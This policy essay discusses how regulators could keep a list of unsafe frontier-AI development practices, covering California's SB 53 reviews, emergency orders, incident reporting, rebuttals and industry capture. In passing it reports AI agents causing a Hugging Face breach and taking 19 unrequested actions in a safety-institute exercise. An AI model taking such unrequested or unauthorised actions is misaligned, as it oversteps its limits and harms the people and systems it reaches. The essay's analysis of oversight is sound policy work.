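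Three days is a short time to investigate an accident involving AI agents. METR published its findings on the Hugging Face breach 37 days after OpenAI traced it to its own agents. A judge would often have to decide before anyone understood the cause. That is tolerable if the judge is only deciding whether to keep one activity stopped for a few more weeks. A time limit also discourages officials from using emergency powers as a substitute for rules.

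An emergency order also stops only one developer, while others may be doing the same thing. The California plan would have the state's Office of Emergency Services investigate after every order and update its safety guidance. A regulator with a list could go further and decide within a set time whether to add an urgent entry covering all developers.

ARI's entire scheme would end nine years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. Reviews of each part would come first, including one by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. A deadline makes Congress consider whether the system works, but it also makes the system easier for opponents to end, since blocking a renewal takes less effort than passing a repeal. A nine-year deadline is also far too slow to be the main check on individual entries. If the computing power needed to train an equally capable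 model falls threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of almost 20,000 in that time.

### California's yearly review

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, part of SB 53, already requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and recommend any changes to the legislature. The first review is due by 1 January 2027. These definitions determine who the law covers, so the review does not address developers' practices.

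The department has to consider whether a company could tell before training that the law would apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. It must also consider similar thresholds elsewhere and follow a federal definition where it fits the law's purposes. These criteria are sensible for a list's coverage thresholds too, especially external verification, because a regulator can't enforce a threshold that only the developer can measure.

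The department can only recommend changes, however. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to the California Assembly analysis. Legislators may have had good reasons to keep that decision for themselves, but each year they fail to act, the 10^26 threshold misses more capable models because developers can train them with less compute. For the list, it would be better to let the regulator change practice thresholds and let the legislature decide who is covered.

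In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) advise California on carrying out SB 53. They describe an evidence dilemma in which policymakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but may expose society to serious harm if they wait. They argue that SB 53 eases the dilemma by making companies produce evidence that later policies can use. They warn that California's initial choices, such as which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports, will shape the system for years.

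That warning resembles Fredrickson's regret about 1976, and it applies strongly to incident reports. If the state doesn't record from the start which practice was involved in each accident, it won't be able to reconstruct the pattern later.

### Learning from incidents and rebuttals

SB 53's reports would give a regulator only part of what it needs. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury. A break-in that hurts nobody may not qualify unless it meets another part of the definition. Most of the 19 unrequested actions in the AI Security Institute's exercise might not have been reportable, even though they are some of the best evidence for the internet entry.

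Under the November recommendations, companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) adds that independent testing would cover training and development as well as deployment. The speed of a report matters less for revising a list than whether the report includes blocked attempts, the safeguards in place and the number of similar runs that had no trouble.

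Rebuttals provide another kind of evidence. After a year or two, the regulator would know how long reviews took and what they cost, so it could replace its guesses for *c* in the listing rule with real figures. If 54 of 60 developers' filings succeeded with the same type of gateway, the regulator could write that gateway into the entry as an exclusion, so that other developers using it would not have to file. If nobody ever rebutted an entry, the regulator would have to ask whether the entry was in effect a ban.

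But a high success rate doesn't show that the practice is safe. Developers with weak safeguards may not file, in which case the filings would come mostly from careful ones. Even if all 54 cleared runs finished without an incident, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate would be about 5%, far above the 0.3% threshold in the example. The regulator would have good grounds to exclude that type of gateway only if it had also tested the gateway directly.

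Companies will share less if every filing might later support a new entry against them. ARI's blueprint bars penalties based solely on a truthful disclosure, and a list should include the same protection. The regulator could also publish combined figures without naming companies. California's attorney general will start doing something similar in January 2027, publishing yearly summaries of the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed.

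### Shaping the list against rivals

Large developers will take part in this process, and they have an interest in the result. A company could propose listing a practice it has already abandoned but its competitors still need. OpenAI, for example, has given up live internet access in frontier training, while a smaller developer might still depend on it. Companies that keep their weights secret would gain if the regulator listed publishing weights as presumptively unsafe. A developer that wanted to keep its lead could argue for requiring evidence so expensive that only a company its size could provide it.

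The proposals may still be sound. Agents on the live internet are dangerous regardless of who says so, and OpenAI may have stopped using them for exactly the reasons it gives. The regulator should judge a proposal on evidence that its own staff or an independent laboratory can check. It could also ask the proposer to disclose what the entry would cost the proposer and its competitors, and look for a cheaper, equally effective safeguard.

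Some rules for revising the list could make the problem worse. Under ARI's blueprint, a developer that demonstrates stronger safety measures can prompt the government to demand more of every developer in the next cycle. This rewards progress, but it also lets the richest company raise its rivals' costs. Section 15(j) has a similar weakness because the industry has so few companies that "substantial compliance" might mean little more than what the two or three largest already do.

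Large developers may also press the regulator to remove entries they find inconvenient. In 1981, leading biologists wanted to make the recombinant DNA guidelines voluntary, and a committee that by then included people from outside biology turned them down. The case for relaxing the guidelines was fairly strong. Still, although the people who would bear the harm are usually harder to find than the companies' lawyers, the regulator should hear from them before it removes any entry.

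Independent experts are also scarce. Rif Saurous of METR told California's Senate that evaluators are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, CalMatters reports. The state panel suggests that officials might assign evaluations instead of letting companies hire their own auditors. ARI proposes passing the fees through a government fund, limiting how much of an evaluator's revenue could come from one developer, rotating examiners and restricting job moves between examiners and the companies they examine.

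Those restrictions apply to examiners, but people who draft standards can change jobs too. Of those who worked on *Trust but Verify*, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, is at OpenAI, and Michael Chen is at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. They moved after doing the work, and there is no sign that the moves affected their advice. Because there are so few specialists, a regulator that refused everyone with industry ties would lose a lot of knowledge. It could let them advise, with their interests published, and reserve votes on entries for people who have agreed not to work for a covered developer for a couple of years afterwards.
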